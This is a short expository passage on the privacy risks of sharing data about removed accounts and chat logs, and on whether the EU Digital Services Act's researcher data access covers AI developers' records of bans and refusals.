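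Sharing data on removed accounts and chat logs can put privacy at risk, since the accounts may belong to real people and the logs can contain private information. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a way to get data from the largest platforms, but it doesn't clearly cover an AI developer's records of bans and refusals. Outsiders therefore still depend on what each developer chooses to publish.
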